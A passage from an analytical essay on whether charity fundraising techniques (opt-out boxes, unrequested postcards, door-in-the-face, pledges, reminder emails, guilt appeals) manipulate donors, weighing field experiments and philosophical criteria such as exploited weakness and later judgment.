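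To test this explanation, Dana and colleagues had another 24 students play a version in which the receiver would never learn about the game and would get any gift as an unexplained extra payment for an earlier task. Only one student paid to leave, though 13 still gave something. This result counts against the idea that the first group only wanted to escape a hard choice, since the second group faced the same choice.

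These students felt uncomfortable because of what they imagined the receiver would think, though nobody had urged them to give. A charity's request can rely on the same discomfort without adding to it, so the wording of the criterion matters. If manipulation means making refusal uncomfortable, a collector who asks once and accepts the answer has done little of it, because most of the discomfort comes from ordinary good manners, whereas one who stays on the doorstep after hearing "no" has added to that discomfort.

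### When an easy way out raises money

In the doorstep experiment, the opt-out box reduced giving. Other offers of freedom have had the opposite effect.

Smile Train, a charity that pays for cleft lip and palate surgery, sent letters promising that anyone who made one gift would never have to hear from it again. Amee Kamdar, Steven Levitt, John List and colleagues tested this "once and done" offer against the charity's ordinary letter. About twice as many people gave when they received the offer, and fewer than half of these new donors then asked the charity to stop writing.

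This is compatible with the doorstep result because householders could check the box and give nothing, while people who received Smile Train's letter had to donate before they could opt out of further letters. That resembles a collector offering to leave and never return in exchange for £10, which by itself would be a clear case of pressure. But a letter is much easier to ignore than a person, and most donors did not opt out, so for many of them the promise can't have been the main attraction. Perhaps they trusted a charity that was willing to let them go, or the letter stood out in their mail.

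In an experiment by the French psychologists Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual, a stranger asked passers-by for bus fare and, in half of the cases, added, "But you are free to accept or to refuse." The addition raised the share who gave from 10% to 47.5%. An effect that large from a small experiment is probably exaggerated, but Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that the phrase increased compliance in most settings. It worked less well when people did not have to act on the request immediately.

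One explanation is that people resist when they feel pushed, and the phrase removes this reason for resisting. If so, it replaces pressure with more willing giving, and no one should object to it. But the phrase may also make refusal harder. Someone who hears that she is free to refuse can no longer tell herself that she said no because the man was pushy, and turning down a considerate person may feel ruder than turning down an aggressive one. Carpenter's finding about delay fits the second explanation, since this feeling would fade once the man had gone, but many kinds of influence fade with time.

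Both explanations predict more gifts, so counting gifts can't show which is right. An experiment could test them using Dana and colleagues' method. Collectors would make the request with or without the phrase, and some people in each group would then get a chance to leave without the collector finding out what they had decided. People who heard the phrase should be less likely to leave than those who didn't if it relieves pressure, and more likely if it adds pressure.

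Telling people that they may refuse is different from making it easy to refuse. When the man asking for bus fare says that people are free to refuse, they still have to turn him down in person. The box on the flyer lets a householder refuse without facing anyone, and of the two approaches, it was the one that reduced donations.

### Avoiding pressure or avoiding a duty

People also avoid requests that they think they should agree to. Suppose Leo hides from a charity's fundraiser because he knows he owes the charity £50. Researchers who recorded only whether he opened the door would count him as a victim of pressure. The discomfort of refusing, like guilt, can be deserved, and arguably a decent person should feel bad about turning away a children's hospital.

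Some of the evidence supports this. People were more than twice as averse to refusing the hospital as to refusing the hurricane center, although similar students asked at similar homes. People may feel that they owe more to sick children nearby. They may also expect the collector to think worse of them for turning away sick children, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Dana and colleagues describe an older experiment with the same ambiguity. In 1973 Samuel Gaertner had a Black man telephone white Americans, apparently by mistake, and say he had used his last dime and needed someone to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it. Gaertner thought they were afraid of appearing racist. They might equally have known they should help a stranded driver and hoped not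 to find out that there was one.

Two results suggest that duty is not the whole explanation. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that turning down their survey was as bad for people as losing $6.20, and worse than refusing either charity. Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to decline a stranger's questionnaire, so people can find refusing very uncomfortable without feeling they have a duty to agree. The second result is that only one of the students whose receivers would never hear of the game paid to leave, although almost half of them intended to keep everything. If sharing was a duty, these students had it as much as anyone. The other students who paid to leave therefore seem to have done so to avoid another person's disappointment.

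A duty to give doesn't by itself justify unlimited pressure. The bell-ringer experiment shows how to separate the two. Whatever shoppers owed the poor was the same whether or not the ringer spoke. They could already tell from the bell, the apron and the kettle that the Salvation Army was collecting, so "please give today" added no information. Yet greeting shoppers, making eye contact and saying those words increased the number of donors by half. Duty alone can't explain that increase, though a defender could reply that people sometimes need a reminder to do what they already think they should.

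That defense works for one friendly sentence at a supermarket door, which shoppers can avoid by walking 70 feet. It also works for the fundraiser's first call to Leo, since he may have forgotten his promise. It doesn't work for her call on the fifth evening, when he remembers the promise and the call only gives him reason to expect a sixth.

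## Gifts before the request and small requests first

A charity can make people uncomfortable about refusing even if it never phones or visits them. Suppose the net charity sends Ella a set of greeting cards she didn't order, with a letter asking for £10. She can keep the cards without paying, but she feels she ought to give something because she generally returns favors.

Critics say such mailings exploit a weakness. By Rudinow's definition, the charity manipulates Ella if it sends the cards to trigger a disposition it expects her to find hard to resist. The weakness need only be "supposed", so the attempt counts even if she throws the cards away.

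In Rudinow's own example, which Noggle quotes, a man called Smith wants to spend the night in a psychiatric clinic after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer turns him away because the clinic is overburdened. Smith climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the officer admits him. Smith has misled the police, who think he is a suicide risk. The officer knows the plan, because Smith announced it before he left, but can hardly refuse a man the police have just brought down from a tower.

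### When a virtue counts as a weakness

The officer's supposed weakness is that he takes his duties seriously. Returning favors and keeping one's word are also virtues, and most people would rather have neighbors who do both, so it seems odd to call any of these a weakness.

But a generally good disposition can still lead people astray in ways that others can predict. Trusting people is usually a virtue, and swindlers depend on it. Returning favors makes sense between people who help each other, because it encourages them to keep helping. Ella didn't want the cards, so the charity has triggered her habit of returning favors without doing her the favor that would normally justify it.

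Read this way, the criterion condemns using the disposition only where it doesn't fit. That brings it close to Noggle's standard for emotions, since Ella's sense of debt is out of proportion to anything she has received. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks an influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles operating a machine, and exploiting someone's vulnerabilities is only one of several features that add to the resemblance. He also thinks manipulation is often harmless, as when someone soothes a nervous guest, so he could call Ella's cards slightly manipulative and see nothing wrong with them.

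### Postcards from Dhaka

*Gift Exchange in the Field* (Falk, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on unrequested gifts, and an earlier version, *Charitable Giving as a Gift Exchange* (Falk, 2004), gives the details. In December 2001 a children's charity sent 9,846 letters, mostly to households in and around Zurich, asking for money for schools for street children in Dhaka, Bangladesh. A random third of the letters included a postcard showing a child's painting and an envelope, and another third included four of each. In February the charity sent its next appeal, for a different cause, to the same addresses.

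| | No gift | One postcard | Four postcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who gave in response to the December letter | 12% | 14% | 21% |
| Raised per letter, December | 7.56 francs | 8.37 francs | 12.21 francs |
| Raised per letter, February | 4.30 francs | 4.08 francs | 3.93 francs |

The amounts exclude gifts of more than 500 francs, including one of 20,000 francs that would have distorted the comparison. A set of four cards cost about half a franc and brought in an extra 4.65 francs. The groups that had received cards gave slightly less in February, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

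Falk attributes the increase to a feeling of obligation. Four postcards are unlikely to attract much more attention to the letter than one, so attention alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Donations also tended to be a little smaller in the group that received four cards, which would make sense if some people gave just enough to ease their conscience. Still, 79% of the people who received four cards gave nothing, so most people could resist whatever influence the cards had.

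The charity also added a line describing the cards as a "gift from the children from Dhaka". Falk explains that this was meant to assure people that the cards were free and to create a gift exchange with the children. But the University of Zurich paid for the cards, and a random number generator selected the recipients. Anyone who pictured a child in Dhaka choosing to send them a present was mistaken, so the trickery criterion may apply here too.

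Falk warned that the effect might fade once donors came to expect gifts, and that an unsuitable gift might do harm. Later field experiments have been less encouraging for fundraisers. Francisco Alpizar, Fredrik Carlsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman gave visitors to a national park in Costa Rica a small gift before asking for a contribution. More of them contributed, but they gave less each, and the small overall gain was far less than the gifts cost. When Catherine Eckel, David Herberich and Jonathan Meer tested gifts in a public university's fundraising campaign, a low-quality gift had little effect, but a better one roughly doubled the share who gave.

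### Gifts in return for a donation

Many charities offer a mug or a pen only to people who donate. Such an offer creates no debt, because anyone who doesn't want the gift can ignore it. Newman and Shen (2012), in *The counterintuitive effects of thank-you gifts on charitable giving*, tested these offers in six experiments. The offers reduced donations, although people predicted an increase. Donations fell whether they were real or hypothetical, whether the charity was familiar or unfamiliar, and whether the gift was desirable or undesirable. *A gift for your donation bah humbug*, in Yale Alumni Magazine, reports that the experiments had more than 1,300 participants and that the gifts were low in value.

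Newman and Shen think offering a gift makes donating feel less altruistic, and they found the drop in donations was smaller when they presented the gift as consistent with altruism. Participants may also have assumed that part of their donation would pay for the gifts. Other experiments on thank-you gifts have found increases or no change. *Self-Interested Giving* suggests that the effect depends on how much people already like the charity. Gifts often increased donations to charities that people did not rate highly, but had no effect or a negative effect on donations to charities they already liked.

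These results make it less likely that the Zurich donors gave because they valued the postcards. If people gave because they liked getting something for their money, an open offer of a gift should work at least as well as an unrequested one. The unrequested gift has the advantage of arriving before the recipient has agreed to any exchange, and the recipient can't easily send it back.

### Badges, zoo trips and pennies

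Instead of giving a gift, a fundraiser can also start with a small request that most people will accept, which is called the foot-in-the-door technique. Coglode's *Foot In The Door* describes an experiment in which researchers asked some householders to wear a badge supporting a charity and later asked them for a donation. These householders were far more likely to give than those who had heard no earlier request. The usual explanation is that someone who has worn the badge sees herself as a supporter and wants to act like one. The experiment had only 88 people in three groups, too few to show how large the effect is, and there seems to be no recent large replication with donations.

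The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request so large that almost everyone refuses it. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to volunteer at a juvenile detention center every week for two years. When the students said no, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only about the zoo. Cialdini argues that the smaller request looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. He and Karen Ascani later got more students to agree to give blood by first asking them to give it regularly for years.

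The original experiment had only 72 participants, but Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated it in Germany and found similar rates of agreement, which they report in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* People who had refused the large request were also more likely to agree than people who had first heard another small request, so being asked twice doesn't explain the effect. In *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Genschow gives the number of participants as 410 and writes that fundraisers who use the technique are "using sound science to manipulate you".

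Whether the technique raises money is less clear. The students in both experiments were asked to give time, and no one checked whether those who agreed would have turned up at the zoo. Thomas Feeley, Ashley Anker and Ariel Aloe combined 35 years of research on the technique and found that it reliably increased the number of people who said yes, but not the number who then did what they had agreed to.

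A third technique is to add the words "even a penny will help" to the request. In 1976 Cialdini and David Schroeder tried this when collecting door to door for the American Cancer Society, and 50% of householders gave, compared with 29% who heard the ordinary request. *The Legitimization of Paltry Contributions as a Compliance-Gaining Technique* (2017) combined later research and found a correlation of 0.22 between using such words and agreeing to give. That is large for fundraising, since the average correlation for all techniques was 0.08 in *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, which combined 21 systematic reviews. However, the words led to smaller gifts, and the total raised was about the same.

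According to the same meta-analysis, the words work partly because people want to make a good impression and partly because they think the collector needs the money more. Need is a legitimate reason to give if it is real. The wish to make a good impression resembles the pressure of being asked on a doorstep, because a householder who has heard that a penny is enough can no longer say she can't afford to give.

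### Pledges and what happens when the money is due

The foot-in-the-door technique relies on people's wish to be consistent, and a chatbot can use it by asking for small commitments before asking for a donation. A pledge tests how strong that wish is, because people who pledge must later decide whether to give the money. In *The Pledging Puzzle* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2021), students in San Diego watched a presentation about GiveDirectly, decided whether to give it $5, and came back a week later. Some could only give immediately, some could only pledge to give the following week, and some could choose either. Those who pledged knew they would make their final decision at the second session.

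| Choices in the first week | Gave at once | Pledged | Pledgers who backed out | Gave in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give now or refuse | 31% | – | – | 31% |
| Pledge or refuse | – | 66% | 47% | 35% |
| Give now, pledge or refuse | 21% | 48% | 71% | 35% |

Twice as many students agreed to give when they could pledge to do so later, but the increase in actual giving was small and could be due to chance. The students' desire to be consistent was not very strong, since most of those who refused to pay at once but then pledged backed out when the money was due. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia think many of them pledged to put off an awkward refusal.

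Their earlier paper, *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2016), supports this. When students made a binding decision one week and paid the next, 45% gave, compared with 31% when they decided and paid at once. In a second experiment, each participant considered both kinds of gift. Of those who would give next week but not today, 65% preferred to stay free to change their minds. A smaller group would give today but not next week, and about half of them wanted to commit to refusing. They resemble the shoppers who use another door because they expect to give in to the bell ringer.

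In the pledge experiment, the researchers sent randomly selected pledgers a thank-you email the same day. Among students who could have given at once but chose to pledge, the email cut the share who backed out from 71% to 48%, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = .051). It made little difference to students who could only pledge. In the first group, students who received the email scored higher on a measure that combined feeling pressured to donate with regretting the decision, but they liked the charity no less.

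Andreoni and Serra-Garcia recommend this as a way for charities to target their thanks. Someone who neither pays nor refuses has shown that she is undecided and probably finds it hard to say no, so the charity can apply what Andreoni and Serra-Garcia call "targeted social pressure". This fits Rudinow's criterion better than Falk's postcards do. The charity uses the pledge to find people with the supposed weakness, then messages them because of it.

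### Telling donors why the gift came

The criterion still doesn't distinguish exploiting a disposition from appealing to it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing the fundraiser's usual words with a truthful explanation. The letter to Ella would then read, "We sent you these cards because people who receive them often feel they owe us something." If she would no longer want to give, the original letter worked only because she misunderstood what the cards were.

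The door-in-the-face technique would probably fail this test. A fundraiser who admits that she asked for £500 only to make £10 look modest has made no concession for the donor to return. The badge might pass, since a woman who wore it because she supports the charity still supports it after learning why the charity asked her to wear it. A pledge with a date for the final decision passes easily, because the donor already knows everything about it.

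Ella's cards would probably fail if the charity explained why it sent them, though no one seems to have tried such a letter. Explaining a visible default hardly weakens it, but the default is still there afterwards, whereas a present no longer seems like one once people know it was sent to create a debt. This is consistent with psychological research cited by Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, which found that being thanked makes people feel better if they believe the thanks are genuine, but not if they think the thanks are strategic.

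A technique that passes the test may still exploit some people. Suppose Ella's neighbor Walter can't bear to leave any favor unreturned. He reads the truthful letter, sees what the charity is doing and sends £10 anyway. The charity has hidden nothing from him, but the exploited-weakness criterion should protect people like him. If the charity noticed that Walter always pays and sent him cards every month, it would be openly exploiting him.

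### Sincere gifts and profitable ones

Suppose two charities send Ella identical cards. The first wants to thank her for last year's donation and would send the cards even if they raised no money. The second sends them only because each half franc it spends on cards brings back more than four.

A charity's motive matters little when it tells donors a true fact about nets, but it matters more when it gives them a gift, because gratitude is partly a response to the giver's goodwill. If the second charity calls its cards a gift but has no goodwill toward Ella, her gratitude is partly a response to goodwill that doesn't exist.

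Most real gifts fall between these two. People who give dinner parties often hope for an invitation in return, and their guests don't feel cheated. A charity can be grateful to its donors and also know that its cards pay for themselves. It could show that the gratitude is real by sending the cards separately from any request, or by continuing to send them after they stop making money. Anya Samek and Chuck Longfield found no evidence that thank-you calls made several months after a gift increased donors' later giving, and each call costs about a dollar. A charity that knows this and still makes the calls is probably grateful.

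## Regret, withdrawal and lost trust after giving

Suppose the greeting cards work and Ella sends the net charity £10. A month later, a friend in fundraising tells her why charities send cards. She might say the nets were worth £10 anyway, or she might want her money back. The cards are suspect under the last of the six criteria, later judgment, if she would not stand by her gift once informed and calm.

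Ella is informed if she knows how the request worked and what it left out. She is calm if nobody is waiting for her answer and any guilt or sadness the request caused has passed. This criterion is attractive because it lets the donor decide. Ella only has to say whether she stands by her gift, whereas Noggle's criterion requires someone to judge how much guilt a reader should feel about closing a web page.

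The donor could stand by her gift and still object to the cards. The philosopher John Christman, writing about autonomy generally, focuses on how people come to want things. Roughly, he counts a desire as a person's own if she would not have resisted the process that gave her the desire, had she been paying attention to that process.

### Regret, resentment and distrust

Ruth, who never saw the ticked box, finds a second £10 payment on her bank statement. She may regret the payment because she needed the money, or she may be glad for the charity to have it but resent how the charity got it. She may also trust the charity less, or decide that all charities do this and stop giving to any of them.

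These reactions don't always occur together. Someone who gave after reading an honest donation page can regret it when her boiler breaks and she needs the money, without resenting anyone. Resentment is better evidence of manipulation than regret because it is a reaction to the method, though people also resent methods that are merely annoying. Distrust can spread to people who never gave, and it can hurt charities that did nothing wrong.

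Researchers have several ways to look for these reactions after a gift.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated satisfaction | Unease too mild to act on | Donors may want to seem generous, or not know how the request worked |
| Refunds | Regret strong enough to act on | Donors may overlook the charge or think it too small to pursue |
| Cancelled monthly gifts | Commitments that donors didn't want | Donors also cancel because they lose a job or move to another charity |
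| Unsubscribing | Annoyance, even among people who gave nothing | It says little about past gifts, and many annoyed people just delete the emails |
| Later giving | Whether goodwill lasts | Donors may stop because they feel they have done their share, or continue under fresh pressure |
| Complaints | Strong resentment of the method | Few people complain, and those who blame themselves don't |

All of these measures need a comparison group, because some donors will regret giving whatever the appeal says. Averages over all donors can also hide a problem. In the invented example, the guilt line raised the number of donors per 1,000 visitors from 200 to 250. Suppose that a month later the charity explains to all of these donors how it chose its wording and offers refunds. Four of the 200 who gave without seeing the line accept, compared with 15 of the 250 who gave after seeing it.

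Only 6% of the donors who saw the guilt line wanted refunds, but the rate may have been much higher among those who gave because of it. If the line made no difference to the people who would have given anyway, it produced 11 extra refunds among its 50 extra donors, or 22%. The same problem applies to the extra refunds from the Republican campaigns' weekly box, and in that case nobody wrote to the donors to explain the box.

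### Giving in front of someone else

In *Reluctant altruism and peer pressure in charitable giving*, Reyniers and Bhalla (2013) asked donors directly how they felt. They paid 211 students at the London School of Economics £10 each for completing a survey and invited them to give some of it to one of five charities. The 103 students in the control group decided alone. The other 108 came in pairs and knew their partner would learn what they gave. After two minutes of discussion, each could change their donation.

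Before the discussion, paired students gave an average of £3.64, compared with £2.55 for students on their own. Most of the difference came from people who would otherwise have given nothing, since 28% of paired students refused to give, against 41% of those on their own. After the discussion, about 78% of paired students kept to their original amount, and those who changed it mostly moved toward their partner's.

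Everyone then rated how happy they were with their decision, on a five-point scale. The results fit the formula

H = 4.10 + 0.079g − 0.25p

where H is the happiness rating, g is the final donation in pounds, and p is 1 for paired students and 0 for the rest. Students who gave more were happier, but at any given donation, paired students were a quarter of a point less happy. A paired student had to give about £3.16 more than a lone student to be equally happy.

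Reyniers and Bhalla think some paired students felt coerced into giving more than they wanted. They argue that if partners had mainly provided useful information about how much to give, paired students should have been more comfortable with their decisions.

However, the gap is statistically significant only after adjusting for the size of the gift. Without that adjustment, paired students were about 0.17 points less happy, a difference that could be due to chance. The adjustment also weakens the comparison, because being in a pair affected how much people gave. For example, a student who would have given nothing alone might give £4 in front of a partner. The adjustment compares her with students who chose to give £4 in private, who probably already cared more about charity. She may be less happy than they are even if she is no less happy than she would have been alone.

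Seeing a partner's gift might also lower satisfaction for reasons unrelated to pressure. A student who gave £2 may feel mean on learning that her partner gave £8, and the partner may feel foolish. Still, the average rating was above 4 out of 5 in both groups, so most students were content, at least a few minutes after deciding.

### Reminders and the unsubscribe button

A reminder is among the most innocent fundraising techniques, because it repeats a request that readers have already seen and can ignore in private. Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, tested one with DanChurchAid, a Danish charity. They emailed 17,391 past donors asking for money for poor children in Africa. A week later they sent a reminder to a random half, leaving out anyone who had already given or unsubscribed.

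| | One email | Email and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave | 0.35% (30 people) | 0.53% (46 people) |
| Share who unsubscribed | 2.14% (186 people) | 3.67% (318 people) |

The reminder led 16 more people to donate and 132 more to unsubscribe. The rise in unsubscribing is far too large to be due to chance, while the rise in giving is only marginally significant (p = .066). Behavioral Scientist's *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, an account by one of the researchers, puts the increases at 66% for gifts and 76% for unsubscribing, but the counts give about 53% and 71%.

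The second email may have caused some of the extra unsubscribing by giving people another chance to click the link. To find out why people leave, Damgaard and Gravert ran a second experiment with about 43,600 donors, changing only a short note in the email. Everyone read that the charity normally wrote once a month. When the note added that only one email would come in the next three months, the share who unsubscribed fell from 0.49% to 0.30%, and giving did not change. Many of those who left therefore seem to have wanted to avoid future requests rather than to reject the charity.

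The promise may only have delayed people from unsubscribing. When the charity emailed again a month later, more people unsubscribed in the group that had received the promise than in the control group. Over the two emails, the promise group lost 134 subscribers and the control group lost 141. One person who unsubscribed wrote, "I give when I can, but not when you ask".

Damgaard and Gravert used these results to estimate how annoying an email is. In their model, a subscriber puts up with the emails because one may arrive in a month when she feels generous and would otherwise forget to give. She unsubscribes when she expects the annoyance to outweigh this benefit. Based on how often people gave and how many unsubscribed, they estimated the annoyance at 12.95 kroner, or $2.35, per email.

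About 1.53% of recipients give in a given month, and the model values the email at roughly $131 to each of them. The other 98.47% lose $2.35 each. The average effect on a recipient is therefore

0.0153 × $131 − 0.9847 × $2.35 ≈ −$0.31

The charity raises about 25 cents per recipient. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, it loses about 7 cents of that in later donations from people who unsubscribe. At 2%, it loses about 20 cents. These losses are uncertain because the drop in giving among people who unsubscribed was not statistically significant.

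The annoyance estimate seems high for an email that takes a second to delete. DellaVigna and colleagues' estimate for refusing a collector face to face was only $3.75. The model assumes that emails annoy everyone equally, although fewer than one person in 200 unsubscribed from the email used for the estimate. It also puts each giver's gain at $131, when the average gift was about $38. If a reminder is worth less than $131 to a giver, a smaller annoyance would explain why people unsubscribe.

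The welfare result also changed between versions of the paper. In the published version, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) report that ignoring the hidden costs overstates the benefit to donors by a factor of ten, which suggests a small average gain instead of a small loss.

Whatever the right figure is, unsubscribing is a poor measure of manipulation. The reminder misled nobody, and most people who unsubscribed because of it had not given in response to it, so they had no gift to regret. A hidden box that makes a gift monthly might not lead anyone to unsubscribe until donors noticed the payments. A charity that judged its methods only by how many people unsubscribed could therefore stop sending the reminder but continue to use the hidden box.

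### Whether donors give again

Later gifts are better evidence of what donors think of a charity than unsubscribing is. Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, studied gifts to the same two student funds at the University of Zurich that Benz and Meier used to compare giving in class and at home. For one semester, Meier offered 600 randomly chosen students a match of 3 or 6 francs if they gave to both funds.

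More students gave while their donations were being matched. Once the match ended, the students who had been offered it gave less often than the control group, and over the whole period the match reduced the number of contributions. The control group had been slightly more generous beforehand, which could exaggerate the decline, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Meier suggests several explanations. The match may have made giving feel less voluntary, or students may have taken it as a sign that few others were giving. They may also have started looking for other charities that offered a match. None of these explanations requires a student to regret her earlier gift, and Meier didn't ask students about regret.

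In another long-run experiment, how a charity first won its donors affected what they gave later. Landry, Lange and colleagues (2008), in *Is a Donor in Hand Better than Two in the Bush?*, went back to households in North Carolina that had given to a hurricane research center in 2004. In that first campaign, some households could win a lottery prize if they gave. Households gave more when the collector was a woman whom students rated as attractive from her photograph.

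Collectors returned in 2006 and spoke to 151 of the earlier donors and 888 other households. When they simply asked for money, 40% of the earlier donors gave, compared with 18% of the others. Donors who had first given in the lottery gave about as much when there was no lottery. Donors first persuaded by an attractive collector gave less when a different collector came.

Landry and colleagues think the lottery convinced donors that the charity was sound, and that these donors still believed this two years later. A collector's looks gave donors no such reason to keep giving. This fits the idea that good reasons for giving outlast the request. But with only 151 earlier donors divided among several groups, the study could have missed a moderate decline among the lottery donors. Also, a man who gave $5 because he enjoyed talking to the collector may not regret it, even if he gives nothing to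 her replacement.

### Feelings after refusing

Follow-ups of donors leave out people who refused. Juanchich, Whiley and Sirota included refusers in *Self-serving perception of charitable donation request* (2024). In an online survey, they asked 187 Americans to give some of a $1 bonus to Children in Crisis, a charity that pays for education in poor countries. Another 107 people only imagined someone else receiving the request. Everyone rated their own guilt and happiness before and after.

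Compared with people who only imagined the request, the 117 people who refused felt guiltier afterwards, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and the 70 donors felt less guilty, by 0.15 points. A charity that surveyed only its donors would have missed the refusers' guilt. Donors' happiness rose compared with that of refusers, but neither group's happiness differed significantly from that of the people who only imagined the request.

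These effects are small, and the request was a plain "Please donate" on a screen. A request meant to cause guilt might leave refusers feeling worse, and it doesn't necessarily raise more money. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used language models to label the tactics in conversations where one person asked another to donate. Attempts to induce guilt were associated with 40% lower odds of a donation. They also got the least warm replies, averaging 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.37 for all tactics. But people may turn to guilt when a conversation is already going badly, so the guilt may not have caused either result.

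### Britain in 2015

A fundraising method can harm charities that never used it. In May 2015 Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old from Bristol who had sold poppies for charity for most of her life, was found dead. Newspapers linked her death to the number of charity requests she received. Her family found the requests intrusive but said the charities were not to blame for her death. The Fundraising Standards Board, which then handled complaints about fundraising, found that 99 charities had her contact details. That summer, undercover reporters described call centers that pressed elderly people for money.

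The government commissioned a review, and a new Fundraising Regulator replaced the Board in 2016. The regulator later set up a service that lets people stop specific charities from contacting them.

The Charity Commission, which oversees charities in England and Wales, regularly asks people how much they trust charities on a scale from 0 to 10. The average fell from 6.7 in 2014 to 5.7 in 2016 and 5.5 in 2018, then rose to 6.2 in 2020.

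The timing suggests that the fundraising stories did some damage, but the surveys can't show how much because there was no comparable group of people who had missed the news. Other scandals could also have lowered trust. Kids Company, a well-known children's charity, collapsed in August 2015 amid questions about its finances, and a scandal at Oxfam broke shortly before the 2018 survey. The Commission attributed the 2016 fall to critical media coverage and to doubts about how charities spent donations.

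Many of those who lost trust were presumably reacting to reports of other people's experiences, not to requests they had received themselves. They seem to have kept giving. The Charities Aid Foundation estimated that people in Britain gave £9.6 billion in 2015 and £9.7 billion in 2016. Donations might have grown faster without the scandal, but a charity that watched only its income could have missed a large fall in public trust.

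### Techniques and their later costs

The table brings together what experiments have found about individual techniques. "Not measured" refers only to the studies named in that row.

| Technique | Effect on giving | Later cost found | Regret | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real match | 19% more raised per letter | Fewer gifts after a match ended | Not measured | Strong for giving, from Karlan and List; one field experiment for the later cost, from Meier |
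| Match that adds no money | Not tested separately | 21 of 58 people said they would feel largely deceived | Not measured | Weak: Kuhn's small survey, with a leading question |
| Pre-ticked weekly box | $43.5 million more for eight campaigns | $2.9 million in extra refunds | Only through refunds | Strong natural experiment by Posner and colleagues |
| Visible suggested amount | Little change in the total | None reported | Not measured | Strong for giving: Altmann and colleagues' large field experiment |
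| Four unrequested postcards | 21% gave, compared with 12% | No clear fall at the next appeal | Not measured | Fairly strong: Falk's field experiment |
| Thank-you email after a pledge | 48% backed out, compared with 71% | More pressure and regret on a combined measure | Measured together with pressure | Limited: one laboratory experiment by Andreoni and Serra-Garcia |
| Giving in front of a partner | £3.64, compared with £2.55 | Less happiness at a given donation | Only as lower satisfaction | Limited: one laboratory experiment by Reyniers and Bhalla |
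| Reminder email | 0.53% gave, compared with 0.35% | 71% more people unsubscribed | Not measured | Strong for unsubscribing, weaker for giving, from Damgaard and Gravert |
| Attractive collector | More raised at the first visit | Smaller gifts to a different collector | Not measured | Limited: few returning donors in the experiment by Landry and colleagues |
| Guilt in conversation | Lower odds of giving | Cooler replies during the conversation | Not measured | Weak: correlations only, from *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* |

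The best evidence of later harm is for techniques that are less clearly manipulative. The harm from reminders is well documented, though few people would call them manipulative. For matches that add no money, which are more clearly manipulative, the only evidence is a survey about an imagined case. Such evidence is scarce partly because donors can't resent a trick they don't know about, and a charity that uses one has little reason to tell them.

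### Donors who never find out

Suppose Ruth never checks her bank statements. She pays £10 a month for years and dies without finding out. She never regrets the payments, complains or asks for a refund, so she would count as satisfied on every measure of what donors do or say afterward. The box still fails the hindsight criterion, which depends on what she would have thought if she had known. Researchers could estimate that by telling similar donors about their payments and recording how they react.

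But those donors' answers will depend on what researchers tell them. "You left a box ticked" and "the charity used your inattention to charge you" could both be true, and the second would probably produce more resentment. To choose a fair description, researchers need some view of what was wrong with the box. They therefore can't apply the hindsight criterion without using the other criteria to decide which facts a donor needs to hear.

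Donors who were persuaded fairly can also regret their gifts. Suppose a man reads the true sentence about nets, thinks it over and gives £200. The next morning, informed and calm, he wishes he had kept the money, but the charity did nothing wrong. His later judgment may not be better than his first. Perhaps he saw clearly on the first day what £200 could do for a child, and by morning he was thinking about a new television.

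Christman's question about the process works better for this case. If the man doesn't object to how the charity asked him, his regret is not evidence of manipulation. Researchers could ask donors "Would you give again?" and "Was it fair to ask you in that way?" separately, since people may well answer them differently.

Neither question helps much if donors persuade themselves afterwards that they are happy with having given. In an experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, everyone first rated the politeness of a request while imagining someone else receiving it. About four weeks later, some people received the request themselves and others imagined it again. After giving, 73% of donors rated the request as more polite than they had before, compared with 42% of people who imagined it both times. Donors who raised their rating more also tended to be happier, though this result narrowly missed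 statistical significance.

The donors may have given because they found the real request polite. It also included a short description of the charity that the first request lacked. But an earlier experiment by Juanchich's group suggests that people do adjust their view of a request to fit their decision. The researchers led people to misremember whether they had donated. Those who believed they had refused rated the request as less polite, whether or not they had actually donated.

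If giving makes people think better of how the charity asked, a donor's satisfaction is weak evidence that the method was fair. The same bias could make someone who refused judge a fair request too harshly. A charity could avoid both problems by describing its method to people it has not yet asked for money and asking whether they would mind being approached that way. These people would have no decision of their own to defend, though they would have to guess how the request would feel.

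## Whether a good cause justifies manipulating donors

A fundraiser may know that donors would object to the guilt line or the ticked box and use them anyway, because the money buys nets. She can admit that she manipulates people and still argue that she is right to do it, for four reasons:

- The people who receive help gain more than donors lose.
- The money is new, so no other charity goes without it.
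- Donors ought to give anyway, or would approve if they thought it over.
- The manipulation doesn't damage trust in charities.

Researchers can at least partly check the claims about gains, new money and trust. Whether donors have a duty to give is a moral question, as is whether such a duty would justify manipulating them.

### What recipients gain and donors lose

In the invented example, the guilt line brought in 50 extra donors per 1,000 visitors, and each gave £5. Suppose these donors get nothing they value in return, so they lose the full £250. Suppose also that the line makes the 750 visitors who refuse feel guilty, and that each would have paid 40 pence to avoid the feeling. That adds £300, for a total loss of £550. The charity gains £250, so the recipients gain more than the visitors lose only if each extra pound does more than £2.20 worth of good.

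| Charity | Good done per extra pound | Good done by £250 | Net result after the £550 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 60p of each pound on overheads, and the rest does no more good than the donor's own spending | £0.40 | £100 | −£450 |
| Runs a museum that its visitors value at £1.50 per pound spent | £1.50 | £375 | −£175 |
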